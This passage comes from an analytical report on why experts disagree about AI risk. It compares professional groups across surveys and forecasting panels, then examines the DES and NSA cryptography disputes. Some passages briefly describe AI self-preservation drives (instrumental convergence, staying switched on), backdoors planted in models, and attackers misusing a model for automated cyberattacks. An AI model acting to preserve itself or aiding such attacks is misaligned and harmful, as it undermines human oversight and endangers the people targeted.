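| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Less / more familiar with scalable oversight | 41% / 15% | 3.9 |

Among Pew's experts, the gender gap in general optimism was about three times the employer gap in percentage points. But 67% of women and 54% of men wanted control over AI in their lives, a gap close to the employer gap on the same question. In the UCL survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their main worry.

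Each of these comparisons covers only one trait, so they may partly measure the same thing. Suppose the share of men were 10 points higher in companies than in universities. A 27-point gender gap would then produce nearly 3 points of the 8-point employer gap on national benefit, even if working for a company didn't change anyone's views.

About half of the UCL respondents (51%) thought AGI was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to worry most about existential risk or the control of advanced AI (5% against 1%). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so an adviser who takes extreme risks seriously may still oppose slowing down.

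Researchers' beliefs about AGI predict their other opinions about AI better than their employers do, which is unsurprising because a belief about AGI is itself an opinion about AI. Their employers might even have shaped that belief. Asking advisers what they believe about AGI is still useful, because the answer is probably a better guide to their other views than their job title is.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, by Severin Field, compares survey responses by role. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Average agreement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI was 3.27 among academics, 3.57 among industry professionals and 1.57 among safety researchers. Judging from the published percentages and averages, only about 14 industry professionals and seven or eight safety researchers responded. Chance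 could easily explain the difference between academics and industry professionals, but probably not the much larger difference between either group and the safety researchers. Industry professionals were the least likely to agree that safety work slows progress and wastes time.

Selection probably explains much of why the safety researchers' views are distinctive. People tend to enter AI safety because the risks worry them, and Field recruited most of the group through one AI safety fellowship, which also funded the survey.

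Field found that beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect self-preservation drives to emerge and to want technical researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. Some respondents held views from both clusters. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

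Respondents who were more familiar with the concepts also tended to be more concerned. One concept was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well. Familiarity with it had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts statistically for about 5% of the variation in that belief (the square of the correlation).

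Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing AI safety research, and that learning its concepts would make people more concerned. But the cause could run the other way, since people may read about AI safety because they are already worried, or skip it because they find its premises implausible. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so by the same reasoning their concern could just as easily come from knowing less about machine learning.

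In a small experiment within the same survey, respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the statements again. Three passages warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents' answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per passage, and five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of study. A stronger test would follow people through a course on AI safety and compare them with applicants randomly assigned to a waiting list.

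### Willingness to work on defence projects

Most AI professionals in one US industry survey felt positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Defense Department, although public protests have encouraged the idea that technology workers and security officials see military AI very differently. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 professionals after Google employees objected in 2018 to their company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project. Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) reports that 38% felt positive, nearly 40% neutral and fewer than a quarter negative. CSET reported that only 7% felt extremely negative. The biggest attraction was the chance to do cutting-edge research.

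CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* reports that most technology professionals in two surveys were comfortable with defence work, but that their views varied with the end use. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and found that they had little trust in militaries. The researchers strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military uses.

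These surveys did not compare employers, but the research organisation RAND did. Edwards (2022) reports in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* that RAND found more similarity than difference in attitudes to military AI among Silicon Valley staff, defence contractors and university alumni. All this evidence predates today's models. It also concerns what people would work on or approve of, so it can't show whether company and defence experts would give the same estimate of a cyberattack's likelihood.

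### Misuse, cyberattacks and biological weapons

No survey has directly measured how experts with different employers frame dual-use risk. The UCL survey came closest, because its open question let researchers choose which harm to put first. Deliberate malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use at 9.9%. When the researchers chose from a list, 59% selected more cybercrime, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*.

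A frame also includes an actor, a comparison and a remedy, but the written answers contained little about these. Karanam notes that few people who mentioned misuse described a specific case, so "misuse" could mean a student cheating in an exam or a state attacking a power grid. The UCL team did not report a difference between firms and universities on malicious use, but it tested only selected comparisons, so this is weak evidence that they agree.

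Security officials are largely missing from this research. About 2% of Pew's experts, or some 20 people, worked in government, too few for Pew to report separately. Saeri and colleagues asked about weapons and cyberattacks, but only 12 of their 272 experts worked in government and nine in frontier AI companies. Both groups are too small for even a complete breakdown of answers by employer to reveal much about their views.

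*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. It collects the risks that developers describe in model cards, the short documents that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and compares them with risks in researchers' published frameworks and incidents in a database built from news reports. Malicious use made up 4% of the developers' risks, 17% of the researchers' and more than 22% of the incidents.

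The documents have different purposes, which may explain some of what looks like a difference in framing between people who build models and people who study them. A model card describes one model, often a small one, while a framework is meant to cover AI as a whole. Academics and hobbyists also publish models on Hugging Face, so a "developer" is not necessarily a company employee. The researchers removed duplicates, so the 4% is a share of distinct risks and does not measure how often developers mention misuse. Of the 64,116 cards with a section on risks, about 85% contained no substantive information.

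Training may matter as well. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) examines papers on the security of language technology, a field that overlaps with cybersecurity. Most of the papers did not mention that someone might misuse the work, and few followed the ethical norms of cybersecurity research. Attention to misuse was highest in papers on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, and lowest in papers on adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to fool a model. The type of problem researchers work on may therefore affect whether they think to mention misuse, even within one discipline.

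A direct test would give all participants the same description of an AI capability and ask each to write a short briefing on it. Coders who did not know where the participants worked would then record which harm, actor, comparison and remedy came first in each briefing. The test would need about 400 people from each type of employer to detect a 10-percentage-point difference reliably. At a 5% response rate, that means inviting 8,000 people from each type, which would be especially hard to do with intelligence agency staff.

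### Low response rates, many comparisons and old answers

About nine in ten of the people invited to these surveys did not take part. Pew got so few replies at first that it paused, rewrote its invitations and began offering a $25 gift card, but its final response rate was still only 12%. A low response rate makes a comparison between groups wrong only if people's views affect whether they reply, and this effect differs between the groups.

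Suppose 1,000 researchers in firms and 1,000 in universities receive a survey, and 30% of each group think the public worries too much about AI. In the universities, everyone is equally likely to reply, so the survey finds 30%. In the firms, 8% of those who hold this view reply, perhaps because public criticism annoys them, but only 4% of the others do. That gives 24 replies from people who hold the view and 28 from people who do not, so the survey finds 46%. The 16-point gap comes entirely from who replied. A real gap could also disappear if, for instance, a company told its most worried staff not to answer questionnaires. The usual margin of error does not account for this.

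Testing many comparisons increases the risk of false alarms. When no real difference exists, a test at the usual significance threshold still shows one about one time in twenty. The UCL team had 51 categories of worry and five ways of dividing its respondents, which makes 255 possible comparisons. If no real differences existed, testing all of them would produce about 13 false alarms. The team tested fewer, but any small gap picked from a long list could still be a false alarm.

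The gap on jobs is the weakest of the UCL sector results. Probably no more than 850 of the written answers came from firms, so the 2-point gap has a margin of error of about 2 points, and the team gave no p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups do not really differ). For the hype gap, the paper gives a p-value of 0.00002, but it prints the same value for the environmental gap and an unrelated gap on privacy, which suggests a mistake. The rounded percentages imply a value nearer 0.001 for hype. In a set of 51 tests, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about 5% of the time, so the hype gap is probably real but less certain than the printed figure implies.

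The answers are also more than two years old. The UCL team finished its survey in July 2024 and Pew in October. As Tech Brew points out, the UCL survey came before the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that attackers misused an Anthropic model in 2025 for a largely automated series of cyberattacks, and that several developers now say their tests can't rule out a high risk of biological misuse. A researcher who named hype in 2024 might well name malicious use today.

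The gap in views between company and academic researchers may have changed too. Company researchers often see a new model's abilities months before anyone else. This could make them more worried than academics until the results become public, or less worried if they also see the safeguards. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the latest round of an AI Impacts survey that began in 2016, reports answers from 2024, so it can't show any change since then.

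## Comparing probability forecasts across professional groups

Two researchers who both call themselves "somewhat concerned" about AI may have different dangers in mind. Forecasts are easier to compare because everyone estimates the probability of the same defined event. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) compares such forecasts across four professions and has found almost no difference between the groups.

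The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys it roughly once a month. According to the institute, the experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, mostly at think tanks. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, which covered the pace of AI progress, its use in science and its spread through society.

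Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of professions on every forecast where a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. They call this similar to chance, which is slightly generous. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce 32 or more only about one time in a hundred. But the same people answered every question, so the comparisons are not independent and false positives tend to cluster.

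A lack of significant results can also mean that the groups were too small, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge. The respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) included 57 industry professionals and 60 economists. With groups of that size, a test will usually detect a difference only if a random member of one group would give a higher forecast than a random member of the other at least about 65% of the time.

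Even so, the typical gap between professions is probably smaller than 55 to 45 on this measure. If every pair had differed by that much, about 70 of the 408 comparisons should have been significant, but only 32 were. Experts as a whole expected faster progress than superforecasters, by about 55 to 45, and than the public, by 58 to 42.

These results contradict the common belief that economists doubt AI progress while company employees expect a great deal of it. They are less informative about dual-use risk. Panelists forecast how fast AI would advance and spread, not how much harm people would do with it. The panel has no separate group for security officials, and only 20 of the 76 industry experts work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

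The panel differed sharply from the heads of AI companies, who had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert gave a 23% chance that progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks, and a 28% chance that it would best match a "slow" scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant. The question asked what panellists would say in 2030, and the institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* after readers spotted an error in how it had presented the answers. Working in the industry does not by itself explain the gap, because the panel's industry members gave much the same forecasts as the other panellists.

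LEAP may eventually help separate selection from influence. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists answered a first-round question again. If enough of them change employers during the panel's three years, repeated questions could show whether their forecasts change too.

### How much of the disagreement follows professional lines

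Professions can have the same average forecast even when their members disagree widely. A variance decomposition measures how much of the disagreement lies between professions and how much lies within them. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean, and the between-profession and within-profession parts add up exactly to the total.

Suppose three company experts forecast that AI will assist with 14%, 20% and 26% of work hours in 2030, and three university experts forecast 10%, 16% and 22%. (These numbers are invented.) The overall mean is 18. The company mean is 20 and the university mean is 16, each 2 points away, so the variance between professions is 2² = 4. Within each profession, the forecasts lie 6, 0 and 6 points from the group's mean, so the variance among colleagues is (36 + 0 + 36)/3 = 24. Each expert is also unsure of their own forecast. If that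 uncertainty has a variance of 28, then:

total variance = between professions + among colleagues + each expert's own uncertainty

56 = 4 + 24 + 28

Profession accounts for about 7% of the variance (4/56). Knowing an expert's profession would reduce the standard deviation of plausible answers only slightly, from 7.5 points to 7.2.

Differences between professional groups can matter to someone choosing a panel even when they account for a small share of the variance. A minister who consulted only company experts would hear an average of 20% instead of 18%. Adding more company experts would average out their individual disagreements, but the extra 2 points would remain.

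Across LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to differences between forecasters and 49% to forecasters' uncertainty about their own answers. The 408 comparisons suggest that profession explains little of the differences between forecasters. Individual experts can still disagree greatly. For example, a quarter of them expected most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

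*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, and differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within them. The professional samples were small, though. About 2,200 invitations to industry staff yielded 27 participants, and about 600 to policy researchers yielded 24, so those who replied may differ from those who did not.

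Karger and colleagues instead separated disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its effects. They asked respondents how likely slow, moderate and rapid progress were, and what would happen to the economy in each case. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about when such AI would arrive.

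The same two questions would be useful for dual-use risk, because advisers can give identical estimates for opposite reasons. Suppose two advisers each put the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack at 11%. One thinks a much more capable model is fairly likely but only moderately dangerous, and the other thinks it unlikely but very dangerous:

- 40% × 20% + 60% × 5% = 11%
- 10% × 65% + 90% × 5% = 11%

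If the model arrives, the first adviser's estimate should rise to 20% and the second's to 65%. A minister who had asked only for the overall figure would have thought they agreed.

Groups with similar forecasts also differed in their policy preferences. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 71.8% of economists supported retraining workers for AI, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public had the same median growth forecast as the economists but supported both retraining and the broader programmes.

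### Forecasts of attacks and catastrophes

The ninth round of LEAP, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, included direct questions about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defined a major harm event as one in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by the end of 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%.

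Only part of that risk is dual-use. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents.

The institute also asked how the risks would differ if AI progress up to 2030 turned out to be slow or rapid.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
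|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

A catastrophe here means the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The cybercrime figures are losses reported to the FBI, which include ordinary online fraud as well as crimes that use AI.

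Reported losses roughly doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If they kept growing at that rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, which is more than the median expert expects even with rapid AI progress. Growth that fast often slows, so the median forecast may be right, but anyone who relies on it should ask the forecasters why they expect a slowdown.

The institute's summary gives medians for experts, superforecasters and the public, but not for each profession. Results by profession from this round and an earlier one on security and geopolitics would be a better test of differences between professional groups in forecasting dual-use risk than the 408 comparisons about progress.

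Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study of 272 experts covered a narrower set of harms over a shorter period. Its panel gave a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 under current practice, and a 12% chance if governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. More experts (26.8%) named weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns than any other risk.

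The Delphi panel seems more worried than LEAP's. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens by then, would happen by 2031. Together, these imply a chance of about 15% by 2031. LEAP's definition covers all AI harms and sets the threshold at 50 deaths, while the Delphi definition covers only weapons and cyberattacks and sets it at more than a million. Under either definition, $100 billion of losses would also qualify.

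Some of this difference comes from how the studies summarised the answers and defined the outcome. The Delphi figure is a mean and LEAP's are medians, and a few very high answers can raise a mean substantially. If five experts answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is nearly 20%. The Delphi definition also included civilisation-scale damage to democracy and privacy.

Recruitment may explain some of the remaining difference between forecasts. Saeri and colleagues sought specialists in AI risk, and they warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned about it. Only experts who said they knew about weapons and cyberattacks estimated the risk from them. A panel's forecast could therefore depend more on whether its members specialize in risk than on whether they work at universities or companies.

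The Delphi panel included 102 experts from universities, 54 from other research organisations, 12 from government, nine from frontier AI companies and 30 from other companies. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so if the files link answers to employers, other researchers could compare the 102 university experts with the 39 from companies.

Comparing the 21% estimate across employers would be weak evidence. Only 84 experts claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and if they were split among employers in the same proportions as the whole panel, about 14 worked for companies and four for governments. The whole panel was asked about top concerns, but even there, the gap between university and company experts would have to be about 16 percentage points to stand out from chance.

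The responsibility ratings might be more informative. The experts rated how responsible developers, governments, users and others were for addressing each risk. This is close to asking the experts whom they would name in a briefing. The panel as a whole assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators. If company experts put more of it on governments, that would be direct evidence that employers affect framing. Researchers should use the first-round answers from September 2025, which the experts gave before seeing one another's.

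In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of forecasts about biological weapons from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with good records. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

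Biologists and biosecurity specialists might well give different estimates, since they know different things and biosecurity attracts people who worry about misuse. But 46 experts are too few to settle whether they do. Even with 23 in each group, a statistical test would usually miss a difference unless, when one expert was picked at random from each group, the expert from the same group gave the higher estimate about three-quarters of the time.

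### The gap between specialists and superforecasters

The largest well-documented gap in forecasts of AI risk is between specialists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute measured it in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They deliberated in four stages, as Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute, and had incentives to argue persuasively as well as predict accurately. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%.

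Superforecasters and specialists differ in their knowledge of the field and their stake in it, but superforecasters also have more practice with probabilities and may rely more on how often similar events have happened. Selection probably also contributes to the gap between the two groups' forecasts, so the gap doesn't show that an employer or a field of training changed anyone's estimate.

Accuracy on short-term questions has not shown which group to trust more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. That is some reason to take both groups' forecasts seriously for events a few years away, but the result does not test their forecasts for 2100.

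The institute then tested whether discussion could close the gap. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes how 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading and debating. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

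The groups' forecasts moved only slightly after they shared what they knew, which suggests that the participants differed mainly in how they interpreted evidence both sides had seen, rather than in private knowledge. They also struggled to name events in the next few years that would settle much of the dispute. The experiment included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it is a poor guide to how experts in general respond to debate.

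In LEAP's 2026 results, superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts to a major harm event by 2050, so they are not always the calmer group. The threshold for such an event was 50 deaths, far below extinction, and events of that size have many precedents in industry and transport. Superforecasters may therefore be sceptical of unprecedented catastrophes rather than of AI risk in general.

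### When every group makes the same mistake

Comparing professions can reveal a bias that one group has and another lacks, but not an error that all of them share. Professional groups have shared several errors in forecasting AI, each time underestimating progress.

In 2022, the superforecasters in the tournament gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The specialists gave an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists were closer, but both groups had thought it unlikely.

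The biological-risk study had the same problem. Most of the experts and generalist forecasters expected AI to match the team of virologists in 2030 or later. By the time the institute published the study, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so.

In a newer example from LEAP, Murphy and colleagues asked in 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which only one had been solved. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. All the professions gave similar forecasts, as did the superforecasters and the public.

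On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations behind the proof-checking software Lean endorsed it the next day. The proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, came more than a year before the earliest of LEAP's three dates.

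One surprise does not refute a 10% forecast, since one in ten such events should happen. The prize rules also require at least two years between a solution's publication and the award, and many low forecasters thought this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. But many also doubted that AI could do the mathematics. One panellist, who cited expertise as a mathematician, wrote that current AI did not seem capable of this kind of creative work at all.

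Another low forecaster dismissed "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests". These probably included one by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving a Millennium problem and would know within a year and a half. The Riemann proof came 22 months later, though it solved a different problem and used another company's model. The spokespeople had an interest in optimism, but their predictions about the pace of progress in mathematics were closer to the outcome than the median forecast of any group in the panel.

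Giving some professions more weight than others would not have corrected these errors, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts in it. For the Olympiad, any weighting of the two groups' forecasts would have given between 2.3% and 8.6%. For the Millennium problems, the groups' medians were all near 10%, so weighting would hardly have changed the result. Individuals varied more than groups did, and a tenth of the experts gave at least 44.5% for 2027. Giving those experts more weight could have improved the forecast, but an organiser would have had to identify them in advance, and their professions would not have helped with that.

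Conditional forecasts are less vulnerable to mistakes about timing. The biology and biosecurity experts misjudged when AI would match the virologists, but they had also estimated the risk if it did. Once o3 passed the test, a decision-maker could use their annual estimate of 1.5% without a revised timeline. Over five years, an annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 1.5%, and an annual risk of 1.5% to about 7%. The higher estimate still depends on the experts' judgment of how much such a model would help an attacker, which o3's test result does not settle.

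## Testing the pattern against the disputes over cryptography

Most forecasts of harm from AI are too recent to judge. The disputes over cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, are easier to judge because they began in the 1970s and many of the secrets behind them are now public. Encryption is also dual-use, since the same cipher can hide a bank's payments from thieves and a terrorist's plans from the police.

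Experts' views on cryptography differed to some extent by employer. University researchers wanted strong ciphers to be publicly available, while officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, wanted limits. The history helps show how much of this disagreement came from private knowledge, training, selection, motivational bias or the duties of a role.

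### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM submitted one based on its work on cash machines. The NSA helped evaluate it, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. A DES key is 56 bits long, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 72 quadrillion. An attacker who knows no shortcut can still try them all.

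Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman worked at Stanford and had published the principles of modern public cryptography in 1976. In *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977), they argued that the key was too short, because someone could build a machine to try every key and the cost of such a machine would soon fall. Other outsiders suspected that the NSA had tampered with the design and left a secret way in, especially in the S-boxes, eight tables that each replace six bits with four.

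Senate staff investigated both charges. *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1978) reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. Most of the scientists the staff consulted thought DES was more than adequate for at least five to ten years. The staff had interviewed people at the NSA, IBM and the standards bureau as well as outside scientists, so this majority may include some who had helped create or approve the cipher.

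The critics could examine every step of the cipher but not the reasons for its design. Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977) reported on a workshop that the bureau held in September 1976 to gather expert opinion on the cipher's mathematics. The participants judged the algorithm sound, according to the Senate staff, but could not assess it fully because IBM withheld some of the design criteria at the NSA's request. Outsiders could not tell whether the secrecy hid a weakness or a strength.

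The secrecy about DES's design protected a strength of the cipher. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) disclosed that IBM's designers had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974. In this attack, someone gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The machine mixes the same key into both messages, so the key cancels out of the difference between them as they enter an S-box. The attacker then predicts how that difference will change from one round of scrambling to the next. If some changes are much more likely than others, enough pairs will reveal the key.

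The designers chose the S-boxes to make those predictions fail. For any input difference to a table, no more than 8 of the 32 pairs of inputs could produce the same output difference. A prediction about one table would be right at most a quarter of the time, and the attacker had to be right about many tables in a row. Even the best version of the attack needed more than 100 trillion chosen messages, about a million gigabytes of data. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

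Don Coppersmith helped design DES and acknowledged having strong opinions about it, but readers did not have to take his account on trust. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had independently discovered differential cryptanalysis and published it around 1990, so anyone could test the attack against the S-boxes. They added a note about the IBM team's earlier knowledge to their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, just before it went to press. The NSA's share of the credit is less clear. Coppersmith describes the defence as the IBM team's work, with technical advice from the agency.

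The critics did better on the length of the key. Documents declassified decades later showed that the NSA had tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two had compromised on 56, as Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts in a history of the dispute. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation announced that it had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. According to EFF, the machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second, so it had searched about a quarter of the possible keys when it found the right one. At that speed, the length of the key makes an enormous difference:

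| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits (NSA's proposal) | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 53 minutes |
| 56 bits (DES) | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits (IBM's starting point) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 years |

The critics' cost estimates also seem fairly accurate. At a workshop in August 1976, one scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every key within a day. Ten of the 1998 machines, costing about $2.5 million in total, could have done the same. The two figures are consistent if the cost of computing halved roughly every 20 months, close to the pace at which chips were improving.

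But the 1998 result does not refute the scientists who had told the Senate staff that DES would be adequate for five to ten years, because that period ended in 1988 at the latest. DES was still in hundreds of products in 1998, however, and over that longer period the critics were right. EFF complained that American officials were still saying that cracking one message would take months on a multimillion-dollar network of computers.

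The two sides also had different attackers in mind. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, told Corrigan-Gibbs that the agency had wanted a cipher that would protect people and companies from competitors, but not from a country making a dedicated effort to break it. Hellman thought weak commercial ciphers were themselves a threat to national security. Inman could have accepted the critics' estimate of what a government could do and still preferred the shorter key, because the NSA was among the agencies that would be breaking the cipher.

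Private knowledge therefore explains the dispute over the S-boxes well. Insiders knew of an attack that outsiders did not, and the suspicion eased once outsiders found it themselves. Private knowledge explains little about the dispute over key length, because anyone could calculate that a 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values. The NSA's duty to read foreign messages explains that dispute better, though its staff disagreed about what the duty implied. Some argued that securing American communications mattered more in the long run than reading other countries'.

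In 1979, Inman publicly denied that the NSA had intervened in the development of DES or tampered with it to weaken it. The denial was accurate about the S-boxes but misleading about the key length, so anyone who accepted or rejected all of it would have been wrong about one of the two.

### Reviewing papers before publication

During the argument over DES, the NSA also worried about what academics might publish next. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the professional society that was about to host a talk by Hellman's group, warning that publishing work on cryptography could break arms export laws. The Senate staff concluded that Meyer had acted alone, but the letter alarmed researchers, and Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman to present his students' papers for them.

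Inman, who was new to the job, went to California to find out why academics cared so much about codes. As far as he knew, only governments and drug dealers bought encryption. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the researchers told him that businesses were coming to rely on computers that anyone might break into, a problem the agency had not yet noticed. In this case the outsiders had the private knowledge, or at least had noticed the problem first.

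Inman first sought a law to restrict publication, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted one. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Wallerstein (1982) describes the group's work in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They did not seek security clearances, and they accepted as a working hypothesis that some restraint was needed.

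The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not assess how much secrecy the country needed. It recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The agency would explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five. The director of the NSA would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three. Neither authors nor journals would have to comply with the outcome.

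George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge that would help build or break a real system, and that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one. Hellman, the NSA's best-known academic critic, voted in favour.

Employers and training cannot explain why Davida and Hellman disagreed, because both were university researchers in the same field and had heard the same evidence. A survey that recorded only employer and discipline would have grouped them together. But their experiences differed. In 1978 the US Patent Office had ordered Davida to keep an encryption device secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, without giving reasons or saying how long the order would last. It withdrew the order after protests. After talking to Inman, Hellman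 had come to accept that the NSA had a legitimate interest in what academics published.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. This suggests that the scheme did little harm to research, but it is weaker evidence on whether the scheme protected any secrets, because authors who expected trouble could decline to take part. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

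The NSA reviewed and approved a grant application from Ronald Rivest of MIT, who used the money to help develop RSA, a cipher that later protected much of the internet's traffic. According to an internal NSA history, the proposal was worded so generally that "the Agency did not spot the threat". The reviewers had more secret knowledge of cryptography than anyone outside government, but it did not help them predict what an open-ended project would find.

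The review scheme lasted about a decade and broke down as uses for cryptography multiplied. Inman later said that foreign governments had taken up the new ciphers much more slowly than he had expected, so the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. Davida's fear that review would become compulsory did not come true either. Wallerstein left open whether the scheme would work in other fields, but noted that cryptography was unusual in having only a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and a government agency with the skill to judge them.

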